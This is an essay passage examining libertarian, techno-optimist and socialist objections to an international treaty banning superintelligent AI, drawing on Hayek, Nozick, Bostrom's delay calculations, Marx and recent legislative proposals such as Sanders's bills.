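Chip buyers fear that Washington or Beijing would use a treaty's controls against them. Libertarians fear the same of every government, including their own. They believe people should be free to do as they like unless they violate someone else's rights, and that the state should do little beyond protecting those rights. Techno-optimists, many of whom are also libertarians, see new technology as the main source of human welfare and think slowing it does serious harm.

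Libertarians and techno-optimists could reject a prohibition treaty even if every state had an equal vote and every poor country received full compensation. They object to the surveillance a ban would require, the limits it would place on what researchers may publish, the idea that an authority could know what not to invent, and the deaths that delay would cause.

### Surveillance and a power above states

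To enforce a ban, someone has to find every large cluster of chips and keep track of the people who might invent cheaper ways to train AI. Because one defector could undo the ban, the enforcers also need the power to act against any state. Libertarians argue that governments rarely give up such powers, and that nobody can flee a bad government that covers the whole world. They conclude that a ban would probably lead to tyranny, while the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

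Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has developed the monitoring part of this argument. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) point out that inspectors can monitor the ingredients of nuclear weapons effectively because these are often scarce, expensive or hard to move. They argue that to check an AI agreement, states would probably need deep access to models, datasets and private code, which nobody is likely to grant. They were discussing agreements to make AI safe, under which somebody has to judge how a model behaves. A cap on training compute requires less access, because inspectors mainly need to know what kind of work the chips are doing and for how long. But MIRI's draft would also open the code and data of mid-sized training runs to review, and the objection applies fully to that provision.

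The investor Peter Thiel worries more about who would enforce a prohibition. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he said that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. In secular terms, he claims that fear of a catastrophe is the most likely route to a totalitarian world state, and that people who dwell on the catastrophe pay too little attention to the risk of such a state.

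Other techno-optimists predict that a ban would fail. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that research would move to China, rogue states and criminals, so that only outlaws would have superintelligence. This objection seems to contradict the fear of total control, but the two can be combined into a dilemma in which weak enforcement leaves the technology to outlaws and strong enforcement creates a police state. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that some level of enforcement avoids both outcomes.

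They think such a level exists today. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that building a cutting-edge AI takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity. It argues that a ban would therefore intrude on the average person's life no more than controls on nuclear technology do. It adds that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

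Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips partly by monitoring power consumption, which allows a rough test of this reply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster at the draft's limit of 16 chips would draw up to about 20, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home. Nobody could find that in a city without examining many innocent customers. Reaching the ceiling in a month would take about 390 chips, which would be much easier to notice because they would draw about half a megawatt, as much as some 400 American homes.

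Negotiators could give up some safety for privacy by raising the limit to 100 chips, which would let inspectors leave many small companies and universities alone. A hidden cluster of that size would take almost four months to reach the ceiling and more than 30 years to reach 100 times the ceiling, but better algorithms would gradually make it more dangerous.

The website concedes that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop, if chips and algorithms keep improving. Enforcing a ban would then mean watching everyone. A libertarian who expects dangerous AI to become cheap therefore has some reason to prefer an early ban, while enforcement can still focus on data centres rather than homes. However, keeping AI expensive requires the draft's restrictions on research, which shift surveillance from machines to people. The interviews and employment checks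 might affect a few thousand specialists at first, but over several decades officials might take an interest in anyone with a talent for the subject.

The draft would not create a world government in the usual sense, because its Executive Council would have no army and no authority beyond AI and the hardware and research behind it. Friedrich Hayek, an economist whom libertarians often cite, called in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) for an international authority, though for other purposes, that could restrain nations from harming others but could not direct what they did. A ban on superintelligence fits that description quite well, but giving two Council members the power to rewrite everyone's obligations does not, and a follower of Hayek could reasonably demand a body with one fixed power that it cannot extend.

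MIRI's broader answer is that a ban would concentrate power less than unchecked development would. Scher and colleagues expect AI to make mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state repression easier. A dictator today needs many thousands of people to carry out surveillance, censorship and arrests, and some of them may refuse. If AI did that work, he would need far fewer. The ban would also stop governments from building superintelligence, so it would not simply transfer the technology from companies to officials.

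This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a few people could build and control a superintelligence. Techno-optimists often expect AI to be spread so widely that its many owners keep each other in check, but few companies or states can afford to train the best models, which is evidence against this. A ban on MIRI's terms would still do little about existing AI, which police forces could keep using to watch people.

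### Research bans and free speech

Publishing or teaching a training method is a form of speech, and MIRI's draft would forbid both for the research it prohibits. Civil libertarians fear that if a state may suppress an idea because of what someone else might do with it, the state can suppress almost anything. McBride and Thierer add that limits on what AI can do might also limit people's speech and access to knowledge. They ask what would happen if other countries pressed the United States to give up some First Amendment protections for speech in advance.

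American courts would not accept such a surrender. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a treaty cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. A more likely problem is that the United States would sign the treaty and its courts would then strike down part of the law implementing it. Two groups of cases suggest which part they would strike down.

The US government long treated cryptography as a weapon. In the 1990s officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court held in 2000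 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

The controls did little to stop the spread of strong encryption, and they did lasting damage to security. American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, so attackers could force a connection to use it and then break the encryption.

The other group concerns nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a federal judge to stop it. The judge did so, reasoning that a mistake in favour of publication could lead to thermonuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish meaningless. The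 government dropped the case some months later because others had published similar information.

The judge's reasoning is close to the case for banning research into superintelligence. Nuclear secrecy rules have lasted for eight decades without preventing physicists from publishing most of their work, so a narrow research ban need not end free inquiry. But the government was guarding particular nuclear secrets that few people knew and that had almost no civilian use. AI researchers have already published many of the basic methods, and an efficient training method is as useful for a medical model as for a dangerous one. This makes AI research more like cryptography than bomb design, although, as in nuclear work, a published method is of limited use to someone without a large and expensive facility.

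An American court would therefore probably uphold a cap on training runs, which limits what people do with machines, but be much more sceptical of a ban on publishing. To justify the ban, the government would have to prove that there was a grave danger and that no milder measure would prevent it. It might succeed for a few specific discoveries, but it would have difficulty defending a technical body that can keep adding subjects to a list.

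Negotiators could drop the ban on publishing, but they would have to compensate with stricter limits on hardware. If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP within four years, barely above the level at which the present draft starts supervision. By then almost no one could train a useful general model. Someone who cares about free speech might accept these stricter limits, but a company that trains models would not.

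### Who can know what not to invent

Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central economic planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular place, trade or customer. No planner can collect it all, but prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it. Libertarians apply the same reasoning to invention, arguing that nobody can foresee what people will do with a new technology, so a regulator who must approve inventions in advance will block valuable ones without ever learning what was lost.

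Thierer calls the alternative "permissionless innovation", a principle he set out in a 2014 book of that name. Under this principle, people may experiment by default, and society deals with problems if they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention would do serious harm.

Supporters of a ban can agree with nearly all of this and rely on the exception, because nobody could deal with an extinction after it had happened. Hayek himself did not think uncertainty ruled out every prohibition. He wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a government could ban certain poisons without harming competition. The limits of knowledge also apply to AI developers, and Hayek's essay does not settle who should bear the harm from a mistake when nobody knows what a new model will do.

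In his later work on law, which bears more directly on how to write a ban, Hayek distinguished general rules, which people know in advance and can plan around, from orders that officials issue case by case. A fixed ceiling on training compute is a general rule. The approval that MIRI's draft requires for each mid-sized run is closer to an order, as is its list of prohibited research. A treaty that relied on a known ceiling and required no permission below it would answer much of the knowledge argument, but inspectors would have less warning of a dangerous run.

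McBride and Thierer also argue that people disagree, even within one country, about what a "safe" or "aligned" AI would be. A ban postpones this dispute because inspectors can count operations without settling it. But it would return when members had to decide whether AI was safe enough to end the ban.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, an economist who calls himself a libertarian, made the knowledge argument at the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026. He promised that Argentina would not regulate AI preventively and said the state is not an abstract creature but "men, officials and bureaucrats", according to Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying that government control of AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He was discussing regulation in general, but a government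 that kept his promise could not sign a prohibition treaty, because a ban is the strictest kind of preventive regulation.

To support his case, Milei compared AI to the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Aries Online's *Milei en la ONU*. He said these inventions expanded human abilities instead of causing the disasters some people had predicted. He also said that the world had about 800 million people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that if the number of jobs had stayed the same, unemployment today would be above 90%. The arithmetic is right, and it is a fair answer to people who think machines must cause permanent mass unemployment. It does not address the fear behind a ban, which is that AI, unlike a steam engine, could pursue goals of its own. His list also leaves out nuclear weapons, the invention that governments have worked hardest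 to restrict.

Libertarians who oppose approval in advance usually rely on courts to make people pay for harm afterwards, which gives inventors a reason to be careful. Milei departs from this theory because he wants to offer limited liability, along with tax incentives, to companies that operate AI agents. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) adds that Argentina is debating a bill to create non-human corporations. If a company has to pay for only part of the damage its agents do, strangers bear the rest, and liability afterwards as well as approval in advance becomes a weaker restraint on dangerous inventions.

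Argentina also has a national interest in AI development. Milei presented it as a partner for the United States, with minerals, energy and talent to offer, and said that the West must lead the development of AI if the technology is to respect life, liberty and property. A ban would deprive Argentina of that partnership, so answering Hayek's argument might not change its vote.

### What a year of delay costs

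Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the harshest version of the argument from delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowdown of AI would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". His argument assumes that advanced AI would save many lives, that a ban would postpone this, and that the delay would not prevent more deaths than it caused.

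The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the danger more seriously. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make extinction risk from AI a subject of serious study. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

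These figures allow a simple calculation. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so roughly 0.76% of them die each year. Suppose that a superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Then a year's delay saves lives only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. (The exact figure is a little lower when the remaining risk is high, since some of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

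On this assumption, a long ban is hard to justify for anyone who thinks the risk is moderate. At today's death rate, 10% of the population would die in about 13 years. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should therefore refuse a ban longer than that, even if it removed the risk completely. MIRI's drafters can justify a ban of several decades only because they think the risk is much higher, or because they care about more than the people alive today.

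But this assumption is extreme, and relaxing it changes the result a great deal. The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction to break even. The last three rows also count future people, and the first two of those assume that births continue at about 130 million a year.

| What superintelligence would do, and who counts | Reduction in risk needed per year of delay (percentage points) |
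|---|---|
| End all deaths; only living people count | 0.76 |
| Prevent half of all deaths; only living people count | 0.38 |
| Add 20 years to each life, measured in years of life; only living people count | 0.25 |
| End all deaths; people born in the next 100 years also count | 0.29 |
| End all deaths; people born in the next 1,000 years also count | 0.04 |
| Allow humanity to settle other galaxies; everyone who might ever live counts | Less than 0.0000001 |

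The third row covers the case where people have 40 years left on average and would gain 20 more. The 62 million people who die during a one-year delay would each lose 20 years, while extinction would take 60 years from everyone. Even if new medicines took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year ban would still postpone their arrival by a year and cause about the same number of deaths.

The only deaths that count against the ban are those that superintelligence would prevent and permitted AI would not. If the specialised AI that MIRI's draft permits led to half of the cures, the table's second row would be more accurate than the first.

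The last row comes from Bostrom (2003), who calculated that, for someone who values all future lives equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The 2026 paper is deliberately limited to people who are alive now. In an online discussion of it, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not argue that this is the correct point of view.

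Some techno-optimists refuse to give the distant future so much weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that almost nobody would accept a devastating war now because someone had calculated great benefits over the next billion years. It argues that people are right to ignore such calculations because they cannot predict so far ahead. This is a good reason to distrust the last row of the table, but a weaker reason to distrust the row for the next 100 years, which assumes only that people who survive will go on having children.

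### How much safety a year can buy

How quickly the danger falls also affects whether a delay breaks even. Bostrom first compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if nobody aged. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

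He then assumes that safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r, and that people die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀). Until then, the reduction in risk from waiting outweighs the deaths that occur during the wait.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in the model is about eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, it is about nine years. The wait is longer if people value future years less, and shorter if they expect a much better life after the launch.

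One input makes the best launch date in Bostrom's model too early. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at one in 40, or 2.5%, so that people have 40 years left on average. At that rate, 205 million people would die next year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive are young and will die much later. With the real rate of 0.76%, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, which takes 11 years from a start of 20%, or perhaps ten allowing for the ageing of today's population. Even someone who cares only about living people could then support a ban of about a decade. But if the risk began below 6%, launching at once would still be best in the model, and Andreessen would recommend the same.

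All this assumes that safety research makes progress during the ban. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that it can. He told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. If he is right, r is close to zero until the technology exists, and a ban leads to more deaths without making AI any safer.

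Bostrom partly agrees. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human at most tasks, because researchers could then test the real system. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing before its full release. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 20%, safety work cuts it at a rate of 70% a year at first and then more slowly, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years. By this reasoning, MIRI's draft would stop development at the wrong time.

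MIRI's drafters want to stop before that point because an AGI could automate AI research and might reach superintelligence within months. A late pause would also depend on companies and governments stopping just when they were close to the rewards. LeCun and Bostrom may be right that researchers learn most from the real system, but their plan works only if that system stays under control while researchers study it.

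Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, and that enforcing a pause could create an apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or end in a dangerous burst of progress if chips and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime. The MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent such a burst, but libertarians like them least of anything in the draft. Because of these complications, Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

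A few techno-optimists would oppose a ban even if it saved lives. Mindplex calls the creation of superintelligent "mind children" humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". No calculation about human deaths could refute this belief, but people who do not share it have no reason to risk their lives for it.

### A libertarian case for limits

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery, but a patient chooses to have an operation, whereas a few companies would make that choice for everyone, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence. He notes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete prohibition.

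A strict libertarian should go further than Häggström, because a majority cannot give away a minority's right to life. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is probably the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, held that people may forbid an activity that is too likely to harm them, especially if no payment could make up for the harm. Nobody can compensate the dead, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay compensation. Nozick also argued that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, nobody may perform it without knowing that the condition holds. If the condition is that a superintelligence will stay under control, no developer can say today that it holds.

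This case for limits does not depend on counting lives saved and lost. Andreessen equates preventing a cure with murder, but for Nozick a sick person has no right to impose a deadly risk on others for his own benefit. He does have a right to seek a cure without interference, and a ban would violate that right unless it protected other people from a serious danger. The case for limits therefore still depends on how large the danger is.

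Nozick admitted that he could not say exactly how much risk is too much. People impose small risks on each other whenever they drive, and a rule against all risk would forbid nearly everything. Murray Rothbard, a more radical libertarian, thought that Nozick had conceded too much. He argued that if the state may use force against people merely because what they do is risky, there is almost no limit to what it may forbid. He would have allowed force only against an overt and imminent attack.

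The risk Bostrom is willing to discuss seems well above what ordinary safety rules allow. British regulators treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most an industry may impose on members of the public. A 1% chance of extinction, spread over ten years, would expose every person on Earth to ten times that limit. A libertarian who thinks the chance is one in a million could still reject a ban without giving up any principle.

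Nozick's view would also add compensation to the terms of a treaty. He thought that when the state forbids an activity because it might be dangerous, it must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, even though he might never have caused an accident. MIRI's deliberately low ceiling would stop many training runs that would have harmed nobody. On Nozick's principle, the companies and researchers who lost that work could claim compensation from the people the ban protected.

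## Socialist objections

Under Robert Nozick's principle, AI companies could claim compensation for the work they lost to a ban. A socialist would ask why the companies own the technology at all. Socialists want workers or the public to own the main means of production. From that position, a prohibition treaty looks misdirected because it would stop advanced AI development without changing who owns the technology.

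The argument goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote in *Capital, Volume One* (1867) that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and to stop attacking the machines. He thought that a machine in itself shortens working hours and lightens work, but capitalists use it to lengthen hours and make work more intense.

Marx used the example of a carpet factory to dispute economists of his day, who held that a machine always frees enough money to re-employ the people it displaces. The factory's owner pays 100 workers £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine. That money is now tied up in the machine, so he can't use it to hire anyone. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have employed about 16 of the 50. The others might find work elsewhere, but only if someone invested new money,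 and usually in worse jobs.

Some socialist parties now apply Marx's distinction to AI. In August 2026 the Socialist Equality Party, a small American Trotskyist party, adopted a resolution that the World Socialist Web Site published as *AI and the fight for socialism* (2026). The party blames private ownership and the rivalry of nation-states for layoffs, surveillance and AI-assisted bombing, and quotes Leon Trotsky's 1927 remark that "the wage-slave can only be freed through the machine". The Communist Party USA's *The dual nature of AI* likewise argues that the issue is who takes over AI, not whether machines take over. This reasoning extends fairly easily to a treaty against superintelligence, though neither party was discussing one.

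### Who keeps the models that already exist

If governments banned new frontier training tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would keep models that no newcomer could lawfully match. The ban would protect the companies that happened to be ahead, much as a patent does.

Non-socialists also suspect AI companies of wanting rules that protect their own interests. Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* claims that executives frighten lawmakers into passing regulation that the executives get to write and that disadvantages smaller or foreign competitors. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the heads of AI companies to those of tobacco companies. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism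 Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

Three days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the World Socialist Web Site published Andre Damon's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026). Damon accepts that powerful AI in the hands of profit-seeking companies is a real danger. But he calls Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators self-policing, because the laboratories would choose them, and thinks it is meant to head off binding regulation.

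These critics were writing about audits, licences and voluntary promises, which large companies can often afford more easily than small ones. A cap on training compute would stop only expensive runs, so the richest companies would lose the most planned work. Renting an H100 chip cost roughly $2 an hour in 2025. At that price and the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft, a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $560,000. A run at 10^26 FLOP, a scale that leading companies have already reached, would cost about $56 million.

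The critics have a stronger case about training runs below the ceiling. Runs that cost between about $5,600 and $560,000 would need official approval and could use only listed techniques. Large companies have lawyers to handle these requirements, which a start-up or a workers' cooperative may lack.

The leaders would also keep their existing models, and their advantage would last longer than under the ceiling alone. If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, a newcomer training at 10^24 FLOP could match a model trained with 10^26 after a little over four years. MIRI's draft prohibits the research needed for those efficiency gains. The ban has a safety rationale, but it would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

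The value of the lead is less certain. A company can charge a high price only if its customers have no comparable alternative. Several companies own models of similar quality, and customers could also run openly published ones. With no better product coming, competition might push prices down towards the cost of running the models. Owners of data centres could do better, especially if the treaty's council capped chip production and computing power became scarce. Some of those owners are the same companies that own the models.

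The wording of a ban matters here too. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September could be much harder on the present owners. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines "superintelligence" to include a system that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A regulator might decide that the best models on sale already qualify, in which case a new federal agency would supervise their destruction. The incumbents' advantage is therefore a sound objection to MIRI's draft, but not to prohibition as such. Negotiators could also answer this objection by capping the price of access to the frozen models or taking them into public ownership.

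### Automation and free time

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argued that automation, solar power, gene editing and other technologies could make the necessities of life extremely cheap. He wants the state to provide free housing, transport, health care and education, so that people can live well while working far less. Bastani did not discuss a ban on superintelligence, but his argument can be extended to oppose one, on the grounds that it would throw away the chance for machines to take over most necessary work and for common ownership to turn the saved labour into free time for everyone.

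Some fierce critics of the AI industry also hope that AI could benefit people under common ownership. *AI Socialism* (Chapman, 2026) describes the *Anti-AI Manifesto*, in which Zhao Levi denounces the industry and then spends much of the text imagining how commonly owned AI could relieve people of toil. Levi rejects both a blanket refusal of the technology and the hope that an alliance with established AI safety circles would be enough.

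History supports the argument's claim about ownership better than its claim about machines. The standard American working week has been 40 hours since 1940, although output per hour has roughly quadrupled since the late 1940s. Workers took the gains mostly as higher pay, and owners took the rest. A country that wanted a shorter week could have had one long ago without advanced AI, so a ban would not change the main obstacle to free time.

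The economic historian Aaron Benanav makes a related criticism in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He attributes the weak demand for workers to decades of slow economic growth, not to fast automation, and argues that existing technology is enough for people to share the necessary work and guarantee everyone a decent life. If he is right, a ban would do little to hinder socialism. His book predates modern language models, however, and employers now often cite AI when they cut jobs. Blake (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”*, reports that American employers announced nearly 400,000 job cuts in the first five months of 2026 and gave AI as the leading reason. But American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and executives may prefer to blame AI rather than falling sales, so these figures do not refute Benanav.

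The ban would still have a drawback. Sharing out a tedious or dangerous job reduces the time each person spends on it, but someone still has to do it. Only a machine can abolish the job, and some of those machines might need a general model above the ceiling. A socialist who expects such a model to be controllable has a good reason to want it built under public ownership.

### Enforcement by the strongest states

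Damon mainly argues that the alarm of September 2026 served to tie AI more closely to "the geopolitical interests of American imperialism" and to put it beyond democratic control. He compares it with the warnings about Iraqi weapons before the invasion of 2003. He was attacking the campaign for a slowdown, but there would be more grounds for the same suspicion about a treaty enforced by sanctions and military strikes. On this view, a capitalist state acts mainly for the owners of capital, so the powers that enforced a ban would use it to protect their own companies and to threaten weaker countries.

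The comparison with Iraq is weak because the White House itself spread the warnings about Iraq in 2002, whereas the president mocked the warnings about AI in 2026. *The silent bomb*, an article in the socialist journal Links, reports that Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose" and that Vice President JD Vance called the warnings a "Trojan horse". If the warnings were meant to serve American power, Trump and Vance did not see them that way.

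Other evidence supports Damon's view that laboratories and the state are growing closer. According to Blake, Trump signed an order in June giving the government early access to the companies' most powerful models for security checks. But the order came three months before the calls for a slowdown, so the calls cannot have caused it.

MIRI's draft treaty would do little to disarm the great powers. The Socialist Equality Party says that the American military used a system containing Anthropic's Claude to generate about 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of the war against Iran. The draft would let such systems keep running, and the countries with the most chips could run the most systems. A supporter of the treaty would answer that without it, these armies would get stronger systems every year. This is a good answer to someone who fears American power, but it would not satisfy a socialist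 who also wants the existing weapons gone.

### Sanders, Lula and the unions

Other socialists want to stop AI development as well as change who owns the technology. A writer for ZNetwork, a left-wing American website, asks readers to imagine a switch that could let AI development continue, pause it until an independent agency they trust had a plan, or shut it down. The writer suspects that most leftists are sceptical of AI's critics and not very interested in the subject.

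Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, has moved in stages towards supporting a ban on superintelligent AI. In the spring of 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that their bill would also stop exports of AI chips to countries that do not regulate AI sufficiently. In June he introduced a bill to give the public a half share in the largest AI companies. In September he proposed the ban, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for one outright.

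Anyone who tried to get round the ban bill would face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, the government would also have to pursue international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and could use export controls for the same purpose. Sanders would therefore rely on the American power over other countries that Damon distrusts.

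Sanders gives two reasons for a ban: the companies admit they do not fully understand what they are building, and a few "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Public ownership, which he proposed in a June bill, would address the second. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, explains that the largest AI companies would give up half their stock in a one-time tax. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions. An annual 5% dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

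Socialists to his left attacked the fund. Blake calls it the framework for a future bailout of the AI companies, and demands that workers expropriate them and control any new technology. In *Bernie Sanders’ meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, written for the group Workers' Voice, Cooper (2026) points out that public services funded by AI shares would suffer whenever those shares fell, which would give the government a reason to support the unrestricted growth of AI.

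Cooper's point implies that Sanders's two bills conflict. If a ban on superintelligence cut the value of the companies by 40%, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $4.2 trillion, and the yearly payment from a little over $1,000 to about $600. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so the government would not make a loss in the usual sense. But voters would notice the smaller cheques, and some would want the ban lifted. Passing the ban before the fund would largely avoid this, because the payments would be based on the lower value from the start.

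Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former union leader, wants international regulation of AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. Global Times quotes him as saying that failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission", but he did not ask for a ban in the quoted remarks. His complaint about bypassing the UN would also apply to a treaty run by Washington and Beijing, so he would probably find a council tied to the UN easier to accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Control* (2026), a resolution from the European committee of the International Union of Socialist Youth, also demands strict regulation, under democratic control.

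American unions have mostly asked for power over how employers use AI. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that union delegates at a convention in June 2026 passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. The teachers' union AFT calls collective bargaining essential to introducing AI in ways that strengthen workers. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that Sanders brought union leaders together to press for the halt on data centres, and that Shawn Fain of the car workers' union wants a 32-hour week. None of these positions amounts to support for a treaty against superintelligence, though a union that wants time to bargain might well find such a treaty useful.

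### The right to refuse a machine

According to The Nation, opponents of Sanders's data-centre bill called him a Luddite. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. The Socialist Equality Party also criticises hostility to AI itself as "a modern form of Luddism".

Historians have been kinder to machine-breakers than Marx was. Eric Hobsbawm's 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers* described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters in Nottinghamshire used a type of frame that was two centuries old, and mostly broke the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods. Marx was therefore unfair to suggest that workers learnt only later to distinguish between machines and how they were used. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) draws advice for socialists from this history, arguing that employers often introduce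 technology to weaken workers, and that workers are right to slow it down.

Marx supplies evidence for this view. He thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. After a long strike in 1851, the engineer James Nasmyth adopted self-acting tools that boys could supervise, and cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750. Solidarity's *AI demands a class struggle response* describes a recent case in which a bus driver's employer replaced paid classroom training with videos that drivers watch alone on their buses. The company saves thousands of paid hours each quarter, and the drivers lose a chance to compare complaints. Such a system could still isolate workers under a new owner, so a Luddite wants a right to refuse it as well as a share in the company.

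This right rests on the principle that people whom a machine would harm should have a say in whether others use it. A weaving machine mainly harms weavers, so the say is mainly theirs, although customers who want cheap cloth can reasonably object. A superintelligence might kill everyone, so by this principle everyone should have a say. The Luddite argument therefore supports some form of global prohibition, but it fits badly with a treaty that two governments can amend by themselves.

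Past bans on machines show that such bans can last. Marx recounts that riots by weavers in Leiden led the town to prohibit the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once. The Dutch authorities permitted it under conditions in 1661, but the German emperor banned it in 1685, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. Because these bans were local, a ribbon-maker could lose customers to a town that used the loom, a problem that a global treaty is meant to solve. A workshop could also build a loom cheaply, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips.

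### An office under four policies

For example, an insurance company might employ 100 clerks, who each work 40 hours a week and cost $50,000 a year. A new model could do 60% of their work for $500,000 a year. The figures below assume the same workload in every case.

| Policy | Clerks | Weekly hours | Company's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses the model freely | 40 | 40 | $2.5 million |
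| Workers' control, with no job or pay losses | 100 | 16 | $5.5 million |
| The union limits the model to a fifth of the work | 100 | 32 | $5.2 million |
| A ban prevents the model from being built | 100 | 40 | $5.0 million |

The second row follows Blake's programme, in which no one loses a job to AI and everyone works a much shorter week on full pay. The programme gives the clerks the most, but a competitor that dismissed 60 people would have less than half the costs. It therefore needs either a law that binds every insurer or public ownership of the whole industry.

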